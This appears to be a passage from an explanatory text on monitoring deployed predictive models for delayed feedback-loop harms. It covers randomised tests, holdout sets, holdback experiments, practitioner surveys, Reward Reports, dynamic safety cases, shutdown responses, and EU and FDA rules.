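Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test that developers can run before they train a model. They assign one of two predictions to each case at random, wait for the outcomes, and compare the two groups. Since chance decided the predictions, a clear difference means that the predictions affected the outcomes. In the simplest case, the number of cases needed in each group is about

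N = 3.841 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

where s is the sum of the two groups' outcome rates, d is the difference between them, and 3.841 comes from the chi-squared test at the usual 5% level. If 10% of borrowers default after a favourable prediction and 15% after an unfavourable one, the bank needs about 336 borrowers in each group. If the rates are 10% and 11%, it needs about 7,200.

These numbers are too low for planning a study. By an ordinary power calculation, a test of this size would detect a real effect only about half the time, and roughly twice as many borrowers would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting it. Gower-Winter and Krempl also assume that a prediction has the same effect on everyone. If a high risk score led to better care for half the patients and worse care for the other half, the average might not change, and the test would then miss both effects.

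Random predictions may be acceptable for film recommendations, but few hospitals would give seriously ill patients random risk scores. A holdout set, a group of patients who receive ordinary care without the score, is easier to defend. Developers retrain the model on these patients' records, which the score has not distorted. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) shows how to choose the size of this group and applies the method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy.

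A larger holdout set makes the retrained score more precise but leaves more patients without the benefit of a score. Suppose a hospital system has 100,000 patients and holds out n of them. Each held-out patient loses one unit of health because doctors don't see their score, and each of the others loses 10/n units because the retrained score is imprecise. The total loss is 10,090 units with 100 patients held out, 1,990 with 1,000, and 10,090 again with 10,000. But this calculation assumes that the score helps patients. In the radiotherapy example, the held-out patients would be better off, and comparing their survival with everyone else's would reveal the harm.

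A doctor who sees scores for most patients may also start to treat the others differently. A cluster-randomised trial, which randomly selects the caregivers who can use the model, reduces this problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider such a trial the best way to show that using a model is safe, and warn that other policy changes and general trends can distort a comparison of outcomes before and after launch. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that such trials are the best test, but warn that they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. A model that predicts each patient's outcome under a stated treatment would also avoid much of the problem, but it needs either good trial data or the assumption that the records include everything that influenced the doctors' choices.

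### Keeping some users on the old version

Online companies can run long trials more cheaply. In a holdback experiment, a company gives a new version to most users and keeps a few randomly chosen users on the old one for months. If a difference between the two groups slowly grows, the new version is probably the cause.

The best-known early work on such slow effects is Google's *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), in which Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang studied how people learn to ignore advertisements or pay attention to them. An ordinary experiment can't separate this learning from the immediate effect of showing more advertisements, so the researchers showed two groups different advertisements for a long period and then showed both the same ones. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what they had learned earlier.

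The researchers found that people clicked less after seeing or clicking on poor advertisements. This can reverse a business decision. If extra advertisements raise revenue by 5% immediately, but users later click 8% less, revenue ends up about 3% lower (1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966). Google used the findings to halve the number of advertisements in its mobile search results. The researchers also built a model that predicts the long-term effect from short-term measurements, so that the company wouldn't have to wait months for every decision.

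Google had a financial reason to look for this harm, because annoyed users earn it less money.

A holdback works only if the two groups don't affect each other. Suppose the Mill Lane app withholds the detour from one driver in ten. These drivers hear about it from colleagues, so the difference between the groups shrinks. The residents are in neither group, so comparing the groups doesn't measure the traffic they get. The experiment could show that the detour saves its users six minutes and still miss the failed requirement. To measure the traffic, the company would have to withhold the detour from whole towns, as in the bank's test of lending rules.

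### What practitioners monitor

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 people in 11 countries who work on ML systems. Of these, 77% said they monitored systems in use, and 70% had run into problems with such systems. The paper cites an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most models in use had no monitoring. The difference may come from recruitment, since people who agree to answer questions about monitoring are probably more likely to monitor their systems.

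Most of the problems practitioners described were technical. Poor model performance made up 38%, slow responses 25%, infrastructure 14%, security and privacy 11%, and unfairness 8%. The researchers grouped what practitioners monitor into eight categories, from accuracy and data drift to cost. None of these categories covers a system's effects on its environment, although data drift can be a symptom of them.

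The usual remedy for poor performance or data drift was to retrain the model. This makes sense if the system did not cause the change. In the sepsis example, however, a monitor that automatically triggered retraining would make a successful warning system worse, even if nobody made a mistake.

Practitioners found monitoring difficult, and those who explained why mentioned false alarms, thresholds that were hard to set and tools that didn't fit their systems. About 40% said finding and fixing a problem took three days or longer. Three days is short compared with the time most delayed harms take to appear, but the figure can include only problems that somebody noticed.

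### Documents that change with the system

A good monitor is of little use if nobody remembers why the team chose its threshold. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Thomas Gilbert, Sarah Dean and colleagues propose recording such decisions in a document that the team keeps updating. A Reward Report records what a system optimises for, why the designers chose that goal, who has a say in it, how they evaluate the system, and what should trigger a revision. Each update adds an entry, so readers can follow how the goal and the assumptions have changed, whereas a model card usually describes one model at one moment.

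For Mill Lane, the first entry might say that the app minimises journey times and that the designers expect at most 100 requests an hour. In the third month, someone would have to add that the assumption about requests was wrong. Gilbert and colleagues wrote example reports for systems such as Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. These examples show that people can write such reports, but not that the reports help prevent harm.

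Safety engineers use a stricter kind of document, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The National Academies cite UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as an example. It requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim, and the safety case is expected to evolve. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed connecting the argument to data from the system in use. When the data contradict an assumption, the engineers have to review every claim that depends on it.

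This suits the relation K, S ⊢ R well, because each domain assumption in K gets its own monitor. If requests on Mill Lane passed 100 an hour, engineers would see from the safety case that the argument for the traffic requirement was no longer sound. But someone needs the authority to reject the revised argument, or engineers may just change "100 requests" to "150".

### Responses that lose their effect

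Once an alarm goes off, a team can choose from several responses, which range from looking more closely to switching the system off.

| Response | Example | Why it may work less well later |
|---|---|---|
| Manual review | A clinician checks each high opioid score | There are more cases, and reviewers have learned to trust the score |
| A limit on use | The app offers the detour to at most 100 drivers an hour | Many drivers know the detour and no longer ask |
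| Return to an earlier version | A bank restores last year's model | Applicants have changed since the bank trained it |
| Partial withdrawal | A hospital stops using a score for one group of patients | Doctors still remember what the score used to say about them |
| Shutdown | The operator switches the app off | People and other services depend on it |

Switching off the app works on Mill Lane only if the operator does it early enough. Suppose that 60% of the drivers who ask for the detour would keep using it from memory. If the operator switches the app off in the sixth month, 85 of the 142 drivers keep coming. With the 60 who never needed the app, traffic falls to 145 cars an hour. After a year, 151 of the 251 drivers would keep coming, and the street would carry 211 cars an hour. By then the town would need a barrier or a new road sign. This is an example of Collingridge's dilemma, because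 the harm is easiest to stop while the street still looks fine.

OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o in about a day because the problem was obvious within days and the company had kept the old version. When a harm develops slowly, there is no clear moment to act. Each month is only a little worse than the last, and the people who would have to stop the system can always justify waiting for more data.

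Stopping a system can also do harm. In the heart-attack example, a hospital that withdrew the model because its AUC was falling would bring back 20 heart attacks. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how consistently doctors follow a model's advice. If doctors nearly always follow it and the model looks increasingly wrong, the warnings may be preventing the outcomes they predict.

A team can make a late decision easier by writing down before launch which measurement triggers which response and who must carry it out. An automatic stop is suitable when a pause does little harm, as with the five-second halt in E-mini trading. For a medical score, it would be better to trigger a review within a fixed number of days and keep a holdout set for the reviewers to compare against.

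### What the law requires

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against any such loops. The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, so a credit model that keeps learning from its own decisions would normally fall under this rule.

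Article 15(4) requires developers to foresee how a system's errors could return as training data. This is only one way in which a loop does harm, so the requirement would not cover many of the loops described so far. The radiotherapy model harms patients without learning anything after launch. The route-planning app gives correct advice and never changes, but the drivers change their behaviour.

Article 72 is broader, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to plan how they will monitor them after launch, and to collect and analyse data on their performance for as long as they are in use. Where relevant, providers must also examine interactions with other AI systems, which would cover the two hospital models that spoiled each other's predictions. However, the Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and a provider could read this narrowly and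 measure only accuracy. Article 9 makes that harder to defend, because it requires providers to use the monitoring data to look for further risks.

These duties do not apply yet, so there can be no record yet of how well companies comply with them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

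Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include actual or foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. They must also consider how their recommender systems contribute to these risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, such as changing a service's design or algorithms.

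This law comes closer to addressing delayed harm, because it covers effects on society and requires companies to repeat the assessment. They must also pay for yearly independent audits and publish reports on both. The reports are evidence that a company carried out an assessment, but the company chooses most of the methods and data. A holdback experiment of a year or more would be stronger evidence about well-being than a description of safeguards, but the law doesn't specifically require such an experiment.

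In the United States, the FDA lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it intends to make to its software, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application each time. The maker therefore has to predict its own changes to the software, which is easier than predicting how the software will affect patients.

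Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise the FDA's guiding principles for these plans because they seem to focus monitoring on predictive performance. For example, a plan for the sepsis model could allow its maker to retrain it whenever it overestimates risk, and require only that the new version predict recent outcomes more accurately. The version that gives patients a 10% risk would pass, because doctors had treated all the patients in the recent records and 10 in 100 went into shock.
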